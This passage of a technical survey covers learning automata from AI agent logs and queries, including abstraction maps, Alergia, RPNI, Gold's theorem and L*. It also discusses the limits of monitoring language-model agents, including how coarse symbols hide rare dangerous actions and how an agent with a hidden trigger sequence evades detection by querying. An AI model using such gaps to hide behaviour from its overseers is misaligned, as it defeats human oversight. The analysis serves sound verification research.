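Each state's cluster number becomes its symbol. The first state of every episode gets the label "init" instead, and final states get an extra label, "goal" or "bad", where "bad" includes running out of time. The state-merging algorithm IOAlergia then learns the model, merging two nodes only if they have the same label and a statistical test finds no difference between their futures. From any state in the finished model, an action and the label that follows it determine the next state. States in the same cluster can still become separate states of the model if different things happen after them.

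Next, CASTLE uses the model to act. A model checker computes, for every state of the model, the action with the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal. To use this policy in the real environment, one has to know which state of the model corresponds to the current situation, and an imperfect model may have no transition to the cluster that the environment has just entered. CASTLE therefore keeps a belief $B$, a probability distribution over the model's states. It picks each action with a probability equal to the total belief in the states where the policy recommends it. After action $a$, it updates the belief by

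$$B'(s') \;\propto \sum_{s:\,P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} B(s)\,\big(1 - F(d_{k(s')})\big),$$

where $P$ gives the model's transition probabilities, $k(s')$ is the cluster that labels $s'$, and $d_k$ is the distance from the new raw state to the centre of cluster $k$. $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution fitted to the distances to all the centres. Model states whose cluster lies close to the real state gain weight. CASTLE keeps the four most probable states and drops the rest.

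IOAlergia then learns a new model from the old and new episodes together, and the cycle repeats. Three of the tasks ran for 25 rounds of 50 episodes, or 1,250 extra episodes, and Cartpole ran for 15 rounds. The results are averages over five repetitions.

| Task | Numbers in raw state | Dimension reduction | Clusters | Model states | Reward | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | chosen by hand | 256 | 472 | −113 ± 41 | 42% |
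| Acrobot | 6 | automatic | 256 | 482 | −156 ± 63 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | chosen by hand | 512 | 1,122 | 213 ± 80 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | automatic | 512 | 1,100 | 103 ± 138 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | 2 | none | 256 | 363 | −136 ± 28 | 42% |
| Cartpole | 4 | none | 128 | 213 | 195 ± 18 | 88% |

In Acrobot, a pendulum with two links must swing up within 100 steps. If 130 steps are allowed, the success rates rise to 82% and 35%. Tappler and colleagues write that the Mountain Car policies complete the task easily, so the 42% probably refers to a stricter target. Muškardin's thesis gives 1,024 clusters for Lunar Lander, while the earlier paper gives 512.

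The Lunar Lander rows are the best evidence that the choice of map affects the result more than any other choice the analyst makes. Both rows used the same learning algorithm and number of episodes, but the policy learned with hand-chosen features landed the craft more than twice as often. It also scored higher than two of the three deep networks that Tappler and colleagues compared it with. On Mountain Car and Cartpole, using more clusters improved the results but slowed learning. By contrast, changing the significance level of IOAlergia's statistical test made hardly any difference.

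The automatic reduction may have done worse because it tests only whether a feature predicts the agent's current action, not its later ones. The key-and-door agent walks at an empty cell whether or not it has the key, so a feature that records the key doesn't help predict the action there, even though it is needed to predict what happens at the next door.

These benchmarks were small even by 2023 standards, with at most eight numbers per state. The results don't show that k-means would find useful symbols in images or text.

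### When the map is too coarse

Suppose a map gives e and k the same symbol, f for floor. Suppose each cell of the corridor is independently empty with probability 0.6, holds a key with probability 0.2 and holds a door with probability 0.2. Then a quarter of the cells labelled f hold a key.

A Mealy machine now has to predict the agent's actions from f and d alone. Just after a door the agent never has a key, because it has either used one or had none to use. It picks one up at the first key it passes. After $n$ floor cells, it therefore opens the next door with probability

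$$1 - 0.75^n,$$

which is 0 for a door directly after another door, 0.25 after one floor cell, 0.44 after two and 0.58 after three. The agent is as deterministic as before, but it now looks as if it tosses a coin at every door, with a bias that depends on how far it has walked.

Every value of $n$ gives a different probability, so no finite machine with deterministic memory updates can match them all. Stopping the count at 17 floor cells, where the probability passes 0.99, would give an 18-state machine that counts floor cells instead of a two-state machine that remembers a key. A controller with random memory updates can match the door probabilities with two states, by switching from "no key" to "has key" with probability 0.25 at each floor cell. But the 0.25 comes from the corridor, so the same agent would produce a different controller in a corridor with more keys.

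The damage is smaller if the learning algorithm can also use the agent's past actions. The agent takes something only when it finds a key, so the word "take" in the trace gives the key away. If each symbol combines an observation with the action that follows it, two states are enough again (leaving out the end of the episode):

| State | Next symbol and its probability |
|---|---|
| no key | f/walk 0.6, f/take 0.2, d/walk 0.2 |
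| has key | f/walk 0.8, d/open 0.2 |

The memory reappears, although the agent still seems to choose at random between walking and taking. If the map also merges "walk" and "take" into a single action, "move", the trace between two doors does not show whether the agent has found a key, so no algorithm can recover the memory.

### When history can replace the lost detail

A coarser map does no harm if the states it merges have the same future. A sequence of symbols has the Markov property if the current symbol, together with the current action, is all one needs to predict the next symbol. For this it is enough that any two raw states $s_1$ and $s_2$ with the same symbol satisfy

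$$\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=x} P(s \mid s_1, a) \;=\; \sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=x} P(s \mid s_2, a)$$

for every action $a$ and every symbol $x$. If the two states also give equal rewards, the map is a bisimulation, in the definition of *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The idea extends an older one for Markov chains, lumpability, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces to Kemeny and Snell in 1960. Merging red keys with blue keys passes the test if colour affects nothing. Merging the two empty cells of the slippery corridor fails it, since a successful step leads from one to the key and from the other to the door.

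Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a less demanding pair of conditions. Let $x$ and $x'$ be consecutive raw states with symbols $z$ and $z'$, and let $I$ be the probability that action $a$ caused the step between them. The conditions are

$$I(a \mid z', z) = I(a \mid x', x), \qquad \frac{P(z' \mid z)}{P(z')} = \frac{P(x' \mid z)}{P(x')}.$$

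The first condition means that the symbols carry as much information about the action as the raw states do. The second means that knowing the previous symbol does not help to guess which raw state lies behind the current one. Both must hold at every time step and for every policy that acts on symbols alone. This is restrictive when the agent already exists. The key-and-door agent treats k and e differently, so the theorem no longer covers it once a map has merged the two.

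Their example of a failure has four states and only deterministic moves. The map merges two states into a symbol B. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the action that leaves B seems to lead to state A half the time. But if the agent entered B from A, that action always leads back to A. The agent can stay in B for any number of steps, so no fixed-length window is enough to tell the two cases apart.

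Allen and colleagues address this by training a better map. State merging can also solve the problem, because an automaton can have two states that both carry the symbol B but differ in where the agent came from. If episodes start outside B, four states track the process exactly. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite the ability to have several states for one symbol as an advantage over methods that make each symbol a state and fit a Markov chain directly.

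Muškardin tested the idea on an agent that sees which room it is in but not which of the room's nine cells it occupies. With the state of a learned automaton as an extra observation, the agent learned to reach its goal in 12 steps, the fewest possible. When some of the rooms also looked alike, it needed 18 steps, although the optimum was still 12. In the limit of unlimited data, Muškardin's method finds an optimal policy if only finitely many beliefs about the true state can arise and the agent keeps trying every action. The coarse map of the corridor violates the first condition when past actions are hidden, because every additional floor cell produces a new belief about the key.

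One can check recorded traces for missing history. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) clusters the steps of language-model agents and then compares a model that predicts from the current cluster with one that also uses the previous cluster. It computes

$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the two models and $k_1$ and $k_2$ their numbers of free parameters. A positive value favours the simpler model. With ten clusters and two possible outcomes, success and failure, a full table has 110 free parameters for the simpler model and 1,100 for the other. The extra history must then raise the log-likelihood by more than 990 before the test favours it, so a small set of traces can pass even if the agent does use its memory. The test can also miss memory that reaches back further than two steps.

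The logs of Cho and colleagues show how much history a map can leave out. On SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next symbol is 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the last symbol, 0.80 bits given the last two and 0.79 bits given the last three. Their automaton uses the last symbol as its state, so it misses the information that the symbol before it would add, about 0.26 bits.

### What a guarantee covers after abstraction

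Two agents that differ in their raw behaviour can produce the same distribution of symbol traces, and no algorithm that learns only from those traces can tell them apart. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ on a stated distribution. Here that distribution is over symbol traces, so the guarantee does not cover behaviour that is lost when episodes are mapped to symbols, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

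For a coding agent, a map might assign the symbol "execute" both to running a test suite and to deleting a directory. An automaton could then predict the next symbol almost perfectly, and a model checker could compute the exact probability that the automaton reaches "execute" within 20 steps, but the analyst could not tell from either result how often the agent deletes anything. Some abstractions have proven bounds on how much reward can be lost by using them, but such a bound covers deletions only if the reward penalises them. The analyst has to give deletions their own symbol and learn the automaton again to bring them within the guarantee.

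## Learning an automaton from recorded episodes

An abstraction map turns episodes into strings of symbols. These strings may be all an analyst has, for example because the agent ran months ago or because its owner shares the logs but not the agent. Analysts usually learn an automaton from logs by state merging.

### Merging without frequencies

The first step is to build a prefix tree, which has one node for every distinct prefix of the traces. Two traces share a path until they first differ, where the tree branches. In the six-step episode, the key-and-door agent met e, d, k, e, d, e and chose walk, walk, take, walk, open, walk. The tree for this episode alone is a line of seven nodes, numbered 0 to 6.

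The algorithm then decides which nodes stand for the same state. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe the standard scheme, which colours the nodes. Red nodes are states that the algorithm has accepted as distinct. At first, only the root is red. Blue nodes are the non-red direct successors of red nodes. The algorithm compares each blue node with the red ones and merges it with a compatible red node, or turns it red if none is compatible. The algorithm stops when no blue nodes remain.

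RPNI, a widely used algorithm for deterministic machines, treats two nodes as compatible unless merging them leads to a contradiction. On the six-step episode it works as follows:

1. It merges node 1 into node 0, so the first step becomes a loop: at e, walk and stay in the same state.
2. It merges node 2 into node 0 as well, which adds a second loop: at d, walk and stay.
3. It tries to merge node 3, which comes just after the key, into node 0. An empty cell leads from node 0 to itself and from node 3 to node 4, so node 4 would have to join them. But the agent opens a door at node 4 and walks past one at node 0. Node 3 therefore becomes a second state.
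4. Node 4 contradicts node 0 but not node 3, so it merges into node 3.
5. Nodes 5 and 6 merge into node 0.

The extra merge in step 3 is an implied merge. Without such merges, the same observation could lead from one state to two different states, making the machine nondeterministic. Implied merges can cascade. In one of von Berg and Aichernig's examples, merging two nodes forces three more merges and shrinks a six-node tree to two states.

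RPNI recovered both states of the key-and-door agent and five of the six rows of its table from a single episode. The missing row covers what the agent does when it meets a key while already holding one, which never happened in that episode. Muškardin notes that such gaps are common in models learned from logs.

RPNI found the right machine partly by luck. After the agent opens the door, the log contains only one more empty cell, where the agent would walk in either state, so node 5 fits both. RPNI picked "no key" only because it tries the oldest state first. If the agent could reuse its key, the same log would have produced the same machine, which would have been wrong. If the episode had stopped before the second door, RPNI would have found no contradiction and returned a single state.

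*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses RPNI to model an agent's environment during training and block dangerous actions. Early on, with little data, RPNI often classed safe actions as unsafe, which prevented necessary exploration. The paper's variant of RPNI treats two actions as similar only if a long enough stretch of recorded behaviour supports it. An older remedy, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), scores each possible merge by the number of node comparisons that support it and carries out the highest-scoring merge first.

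### Alergia

RPNI fails when the agent or its environment behaves randomly, because a single unusual action counts as a contradiction. Alergia (Carrasco and Oncina, 1994) instead compares frequencies to learn a PDFA. Hudák and colleagues use Alergia to extract their controllers.

Consider the memoryless agent in the slippery corridor, where each symbol combines an observation with an action. In 1,000 episodes, the expected counts near the top of the prefix tree are:

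| Trace so far | Episodes | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1,000 | e/walk 1,000 |
| e/walk | 1,000 | e/walk 100, k/take 900 |
| e/walk, e/walk | 100 | e/walk 10, k/take 90 |
| e/walk, k/take | 900 | k/take 90, e/walk 810 |
| e/walk, k/take, e/walk | 810 | e/walk 81, d/open 729 |
| e/walk, k/take, e/walk, d/open | 729 | end 729 |

Suppose $n_1$ episodes reach one node and $f_1$ of them continue with a given symbol, and $n_2$ and $f_2$ are the same counts at another node. Alergia accepts the two frequencies as compatible if

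$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}},$$

where the analyst chooses $\alpha$. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After $n$ independent trials, an observed frequency differs from the true probability by $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ or more with probability at most $\alpha$. Alergia allows each node its own margin of error and adds the two margins. If the true probabilities are equal, the test therefore separates the nodes wrongly with probability at most $2\alpha$.

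Two nodes must pass this test for every symbol, and so must their successors, all the way down the tree. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) sets out these conditions for IOAlergia, the version of Alergia that CASTLE uses. IOAlergia compares frequencies separately for each input. The original also compares how often traces end at each node.

In the corridor, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the second and third rows of the table have identical frequencies, so Alergia merges them, which creates a loop for slips at the first cell. k/take would then lead from the merged state to two different nodes, so Alergia also folds the 90 episodes at one node into the 900 at the other. The fifth row also follows e/walk, but k/take comes next in none of its 810 episodes, compared with 900 of 1,000 in the second row. This difference of 0.9 is far above the threshold of about 0.09, so the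 two empty cells become separate states.

Finally, Alergia divides each count by the total for its state. The first empty cell has about 1,111 visits, of which 111 continue with e/walk and 1,000 with k/take. This gives the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, as in the true five-state PDFA. With less data, the probabilities are less accurate. In Muškardin's example, a coffee machine serves coffee 90% of the time, but the learned probability is about 86%, because the log contains six successes in seven attempts.

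To model the agent without its environment, the analyst treats observations as inputs and actions as outputs, and normalises the counts separately for each observation.

### Small logs give small automata

Suppose the agent opens the door in 70 of 100 episodes at one node and in 20 of 50 at another. The frequencies differ by 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 40} = 0.241 \times 1.358 \approx 0.33,$$

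so Alergia merges the nodes, provided their other frequencies also pass. With ten times the data, 700 of 1,000 and 200 of 500, the threshold falls to about 0.10 and the nodes stay apart. The agent hasn't changed, but its automaton has gained a state.

So a small automaton may reflect a simple agent or only a short log. Alergia tends to merge nodes because adding the two margins sets a high threshold for keeping them apart. It merges two nodes with frequencies of 70/100 and 20/50, although an ordinary test for comparing two proportions would put the chance of a gap that large at about 1 in 2,500 if the true probabilities were equal. When seven or fewer episodes reach each of two nodes, the threshold at $\alpha = 0.05$ is above 1, so no difference in frequency can keep them apart. Most nodes of a prefix tree lie deep in the tree, where few episodes reach them. Even the two empty cells of the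 corridor would be merged after ten episodes if k/take followed in 9 of 10 cases at one and 0 of 8 at the other, since the difference of 0.9 would be below the threshold of 0.91.

Real logs can be nearly this small. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied Alergia to an agent that tries to take control of deliberately vulnerable computers, using 20 runs for each of 12 machines. In the learned model for one machine, an agent that has just found out it may run any command as administrator takes control immediately in 30% of cases. If each run passed through that state once, this is 6 runs out of 20, and Hoeffding's inequality at $\alpha = 0.05$ gives an interval from 0 to about 60% for the true probability. The model is a fair summary of the 20 runs, but a much less reliable guide to what the agent would do in the next thousand.

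Alergia can also fail to merge equivalent states. It merges two states only if every comparison between their subtrees succeeds, so one chance difference blocks the merge. *FlexFringe* (2022), a software package for learning automata, offers a likelihood-ratio test that avoids this by evaluating a merge and all the merges it implies together.

### Gold's theorem

Logs record only what the agent did, so they contain no examples of traces it would never produce. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that the lack of such examples is a serious obstacle to learning. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of strings, and a learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time. The learner guesses the language after each string, and every string in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many strings, its guess is correct and never changes again. As *On the Limits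 of Language Generation* (2024) sets out, no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

The proof constructs a sequence of examples on which the learner fails. Suppose the infinite language contains ed, eed, eeed and so on, with one or more empty cells before the door. The sequence starts by repeating ed. Since {ed} might be the whole language, the learner must eventually guess it. The sequence then adds eed and repeats both strings until the learner guesses {ed, eed}, and continues in the same way. Either the learner fails to identify one of these finite languages, or it sees every string of the infinite language and never stops changing its guess.

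Finite automata can describe every finite language and many infinite ones, so the theorem applies to them. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results "drastically negative". Those results hold even for learners with unlimited data and computing time.

One solution is to use negative examples, which rule out guesses that are too large. Logs of a deterministic agent contain some negative examples if the analyst treats actions as outputs. For example, an agent that walked past a door did not open it there. This is why RPNI could find a contradiction in the six-step episode. Another solution is to consider fewer languages. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples, and they include every finite collection. Fixing the alphabet and the maximum number of states leaves only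 finitely many automata, so a learner can identify their languages from positive examples.

A third way to avoid Gold's result is to use the frequencies of traces. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* notes that Gold requires the learner to succeed for every order of presentation, "no matter how bizarre or misleading". The proof depends on a misleading order. Independent episodes from an unchanging agent and environment do not arrive in such an order. If eed makes up a tenth of all traces, the chance that it is missing from 100 episodes is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The absence of eed from 100 episodes is therefore good evidence that it is rare or impossible.

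*Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) presents algorithms that can use a random sample to identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) that generates the sampled distribution. Their running time grows linearly with the size of the sample. Identifying the automaton this way does not contradict Gold's result, because Carrasco and Oncina assume that a PDFA generates the traces and that its probabilities stay fixed. A log that spans a model update or a change of prompt breaks the second assumption. The number of episodes needed to learn a PDFA depends on how different its states are.

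### One state per activity

Cho and colleagues applied a much simpler merging rule to twelve public datasets, mostly logs of language-model agents. After building the prefix tree, they merge all nodes that follow the same symbol, which they call an activity, regardless of what comes before or after it. They then drop any transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. The resulting automaton always has one state per activity plus a start state. Construction took between 1 and 110 milliseconds.

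They built each automaton from 80% of the traces and measured its replay fitness on the rest. The last two columns of the table give the number of states that Alergia and their version of RPNI produced from the same traces.

| Dataset | Task | Traces | Activities | States | Held-out fitness | Alergia states | RPNI states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | several agents together | 184 | 8 | 9 | 1.000 | 12 | 971 |
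| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 1.000 | 10 | 11,631 |
| Mind2Web | web browsing | 500 | 7 | 8 | 1.000 | 8 | 476 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 1.000 | 23 | 6,506 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 1.000 | 15 | 899 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 1.000 | 25 | 14,249 |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 1.000 | 75 | 63,897 |
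| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.999 | 35 | 59,510 |
| OSWorld | desktop use | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 0.997 | 31 | 38,232 |
| AgentNet | desktop use | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 1.000 | 45 | 62,495 |
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 1.000 | 24 | 21,255 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 1.000 | 149 | 382 |

Cho and colleagues report that their automata are 15 to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's, but this is weak evidence about RPNI because they gave it no negative examples. RPNI merges nodes unless it finds a contradiction, so without negative examples it should have merged everything into one state, as EDSM did in the same comparison. Their version of RPNI evidently follows a more cautious rule, and it also hit a two-minute time limit on most datasets. On SWE-agent it seems to have merged nothing, since the size of its automaton, 59,510, is also the size their project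 page gives for the prefix tree.

The comparison with Alergia is more informative. Their version of Alergia labels each state with an activity and never merges states with different labels, so it can't return fewer states than the last-activity rule. On SWE-smith, Mind2Web and ATBench it returned exactly as many, so it found no significant evidence that the next step depends on activities before the last one. On the three datasets with 5,000 traces or more, it returned 17 to 124 extra states. Cho and colleagues explain that with more data the test separates states that "share structure but differ in probability distributions", and they consider this a weakness of Alergia. But if the probabilities differ after the same activity, the log shows a dependence on earlier activities. This dependence may come from the environment or from pooling different tasks and models, rather than from the agent's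 own memory.

Replay fitness is a weak test of an automaton. EDSM's single-state automaton accepts any sequence, so it scored 1.000 on every dataset. On the eight labelled datasets of real traces, the last-activity automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real traces with their steps shuffled. They were less sensitive to missing steps, accepting 39% of the telecom traces from which Cho and colleagues had deleted one symbol.

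### What the last-activity rule forgets

The predictions of these automata depend only on the last activity, so they agree to within 0.0009 bits with those of a bigram table, which lists how often each symbol follows each other symbol.

For the slippery corridor, the rule gives four states instead of five because it merges the two empty cells. From the merged state, the next step is e/walk with probability 0.1, k/take with 0.45 and d/open with 0.45. The automaton can replay every real episode, but it also allows the agent to go from the first empty cell straight to the door. A model checker would therefore compute a 50% probability of opening the door without first taking the key, when the true probability is zero.

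The joint automaton for four language models on tau2-bench replays all their traces because it contains every transition that any of them used. When Cho and colleagues built an automaton from one model's logs and replayed the other models' traces, average fitness fell to 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom, which shows that the models use very similar but not identical sets of transitions.

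They also built separate automata for successful and failed SWE-agent runs. The successful runs used 9 of the 25 states and the failed runs used all 25, a difference they describe as focused behaviour versus chaotic exploration. But the log has about five times as many failures as successes, and the 16 states found only in failures all represent rare variants of tool output. A larger sample would contain more of these variants even if failing agents behaved no differently.

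### Predicting failures and next steps

To predict failure, Cho and colleagues replayed each trace through the automaton and recorded features for each state, such as visit count, message length and error rate. They added measures of how improbable the trace was and trained a classifier on all these features. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The other columns show how often GPT-4.1 mini correctly predicted an agent's next activity. It received either the automaton's probabilities and common continuations or the output of Agent Workflow Memory, which collects typical sequences from successful runs.

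| Dataset | Failure AUROC | Next step, with automaton | Next step, with workflow memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | 0.941 | 45.6% | 28.5% |
| WebArena | 0.903 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| ATBench | 0.894 | 62.5% | 47.8% |
| AgentNet | 0.890 | – | – |
| tau2-bench airline | 0.864 | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| SWE-agent | 0.799 | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| tau2-bench retail | 0.779 | 65.1% | 52.9% |
| OSWorld | 0.774 | 70.7% | 55.0% |
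| SWE-smith | 0.703 | 100.0% | 74.7% |

Replay fitness alone predicts failure no better than chance. The features do much better, but many, such as message lengths and error rates, come from the logs, not the automaton. In a like-for-like test on SWE-agent, a simple classifier scored 0.813 with the per-state features and 0.793 with statistics of the activity sequence alone. On SWE-smith, the corresponding best scores were 0.718 and 0.708. Alergia's automata gave worse features than the last-activity automata on eight of nine datasets and tied on the ninth, probably because they have more states and so fewer observations per state.

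Cho and colleagues also tested a monitor that raises an alarm during a run if the agent loops too often. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of failures (recall), and 85.9% of its alarms were correct (precision). But 84.3% of all runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often. It would also have had a slightly higher F1 score, which combines recall and precision, at 0.914 compared with the monitor's 0.904.

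The automata clearly help predict the next step. On average over five datasets, knowing the automaton's state cuts the uncertainty about the next activity from 2.44 bits to 0.93. The version of RPNI tested did worse than no context, at 3.40 bits, because it spreads the data over so many states. A regression on longer stretches of the trace lowered the uncertainty more than the automaton's state did, to 0.75 bits without the automaton and 0.73 with it.

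The loss from ignoring earlier steps is larger when measured by how often the single most likely next activity is correct. Using counts alone, the automaton was right 65.7% of the time on SWE-agent and 61.8% on telecom. A small recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier steps, reached 85.0% and 81.2% on test sets of the same size. The automaton's 100% on SWE-smith is hard to explain, because about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the next activity remain once the last one is known, and the recurrent network reached only 85.8%.

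### A bound on the number of traces

Cho and colleagues prove a guarantee for their construction. Let $r$ be the number of transitions in the automaton that unlimited data would produce, and suppose each of them appears in a random trace with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The chance that $N$ independent traces all miss a given transition is at most $(1-p_{\min})^N \le e^{-Np_{\min}}$. The chance that they miss at least one of the $r$ transitions is then at most $r e^{-Np_{\min}}$, which is no more than $\delta$ if

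$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln\frac{r}{\delta}.$$

For SWE-agent they take $r = 51$, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. This gives $100 \times \ln 1020 \approx 693$ traces.

The proof leaves out the step that generally drops transitions seen only once. Requiring each transition to appear in two traces raises the number to about 920.

The choice of $p_{\min}$ matters more. Cho and colleagues suggest that the bound is conservative, but they also report that new rare commands kept appearing in the SWE-agent logs until about 1,200 traces. A command that occurs in 1% of traces has only about a 6 in a million chance of not appearing in the first 1,200. Some transitions must therefore be much rarer than 1%. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$ and the same $r$, the bound is about 6,900 traces, more than three times the size of the dataset. An analyst looking for rare and dangerous actions needs a small $p_{\min}$,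 but can't determine its value from the log.

The bound also covers only which transitions exist, not how often the agent takes them. For the frequencies, Cho and colleagues prove a second bound, under which the estimated probabilities at a state with $n$ visits are off by more than $\varepsilon$ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute errors), apart from a small correction for smoothing, with probability at most

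$$2|\mathcal{A}|\exp\left(-\frac{8n\varepsilon^2}{|\mathcal{A}|^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of activities. With 24 activities, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires about 49,000 visits to the state. The SWE-agent logs contain a few thousand per state on average. The true errors are probably much smaller than this bound allows, but the bound itself guarantees little at that size.

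Both results concern the table of which activity follows which, even with unlimited data, and Cho and colleagues state that they do not recover the process that generated the traces. The slippery corridor has six transitions, and the rarest, a slip at the key, appears in a tenth of episodes. By the first bound, 48 episodes are enough to see all six with 95% confidence. The automaton would then have every transition in the table but would still give the agent an even chance of opening the door without the key.

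## Learning an automaton by querying the agent

The key-and-door agent's six-step episode left one row of its table blank because the agent never met a key while already holding one. An analyst who can choose what the agent observes can fill this gap by showing it two keys in a row. L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, determines which histories to try.

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns what the agent does after a chosen history. The name comes from Angluin's original setting, where the query checks whether a string is a member of an unknown language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the agent's behavior after every history. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, a history after which the two act differently.

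### The observation table

L* keeps the agent's answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a history and each column to a test, a short sequence of observations that follows the history. Each cell holds the agent's actions during that test after that history. Two histories with different rows belong to different classes under the finite-memory theorem. L* treats histories with equal rows as one state until a test distinguishes them.

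The upper rows stand for the states found so far. The lower rows extend each upper history by one observation to find where each transition leads. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) works through the original version, in which every cell is yes or no. For a Mealy machine, starting with one test per observation is convenient.

With the key-and-door agent, L* starts with only the empty history in the upper part of the table and e, k and d in the lower part. The agent acts the same way after e or d as it does at the start, but differently after k. The test d separates k from the empty history, because the agent opens the door after k but walks past it at the start. A table is closed if every lower row also appears in the upper part. The row for k does not, so the table is not closed, and L* moves k to the upper part and adds its extensions ke, kk and kd to the lower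 part.

| Part | History | Test e | Test k | Test d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | walk | take | walk |
| upper | k | walk | walk | open |
| lower | e | walk | take | walk |
| lower | d | walk | take | walk |
| lower | ke | walk | walk | open |
| lower | kk | walk | walk | open |
| lower | kd | walk | take | walk |

The table is now closed, and L* can propose a hypothesis machine with one state for each distinct upper row. It finds where a transition leads by looking up the row of the extended history. The row of kd equals that of the empty history, so a door leads from "has key" back to "no key". Finding the other transitions in the same way gives the agent's full six-row table, including the row that RPNI could not learn. The equivalence query then finds no counterexample.

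The observation table has 21 cells, but 15 runs of the agent are enough to fill it because one run can fill several cells. For example, a run through k, e, e also shows what the agent does after k and after k, e.

### Counterexamples and consistency

The four-state agent can carry up to three keys and uses one at each door. In one-step tests, it behaves the same after picking up one key as after two, walking at e, taking at k and opening at d. L* gets a closed table with only two distinct rows and proposes a machine whose states mean "no keys" and "some keys". In this machine, opening a door always uses up the last key.

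The proposed machine matches the agent on every history of up to three observations and on all but two of the 81 histories of length four. On k, k, d, d, the machine walks past the second door, but the agent opens it. On k, k, k, k, the machine takes a fourth key, but the agent leaves it.

Suppose the equivalence query returns kkdd. L* adds this history and all its prefixes to the upper part. A table is consistent if equal upper rows stay equal after any further observation. This one is inconsistent, because the rows of k and kk are equal but those of kd and kkd differ: the agent opens the next door after kkd but not after kd. L* repairs the table by adding a test, which consists of the observation that exposed the difference followed by the test on which the rows differed. Both are d here, so the new test is dd. With one key the agent opens the first door and walks past the second, while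 with two keys it opens both, so k and kk become separate states. The row of kkk is also new, because after kkk the agent leaves further keys alone. Once L* moves kkk to the upper part, the table has all four states.

### How many queries L* needs

Let $n$ be the number of states in the smallest machine that matches the agent. Equivalent histories always have equal rows, so the table never has more than $n$ distinct rows. Each repair adds at least one. Each counterexample forces at least one repair, because the proposal is the smallest machine that fits the table and any different machine that fits has more states. L* therefore meets at most $n-1$ counterexamples and makes at most $n$ equivalence queries. If the longest counterexample has length $m$, the table has at most

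$$\big(1 + |O|\,(n + m(n-1))\big)\,\big(|O| + n - 1\big)$$

cells. For the three-key agent this limit is 294, and the run above fills 76. With 20 observation symbols, 50 states and counterexamples of length 100, the limit is about 6.8 million. Long counterexamples are expensive, so implementations usually look for short ones.

If the agent is finite-state and every answer to an equivalence query is correct, L* is guaranteed to return the smallest machine that matches the agent everywhere, after a number of queries polynomial in $n$, $m$ and $|O|$.

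An analyst cannot meet the second condition by asking more membership queries. For example, an agent might follow the key-and-door table until it has seen one particular sequence of ten observations, and from then on never open a door. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ candidates for the sequence, and in the worst case the analyst has to try nearly all of them, although the agent needs only a few extra states. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud note in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* that answering equivalence queries about a recurrent network is undecidable in general.

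### Random tests instead of equivalence queries

Angluin's own remedy was to replace the equivalence query with random tests. The analyst draws histories from some distribution $D$, runs the agent and the proposed machine on each, and accepts the machine if the two always act the same way. If they ever differ, that history is the counterexample. For the $i$-th proposal, the number of tests is

$$r_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right) \right\rceil.$$

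With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first proposal requires 369 tests and the tenth requires 993. All ten together require about 6,800.

Call a proposal bad if it disagrees with the agent on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the histories in $D$. The probability that a bad $i$-th proposal passes all its tests is at most

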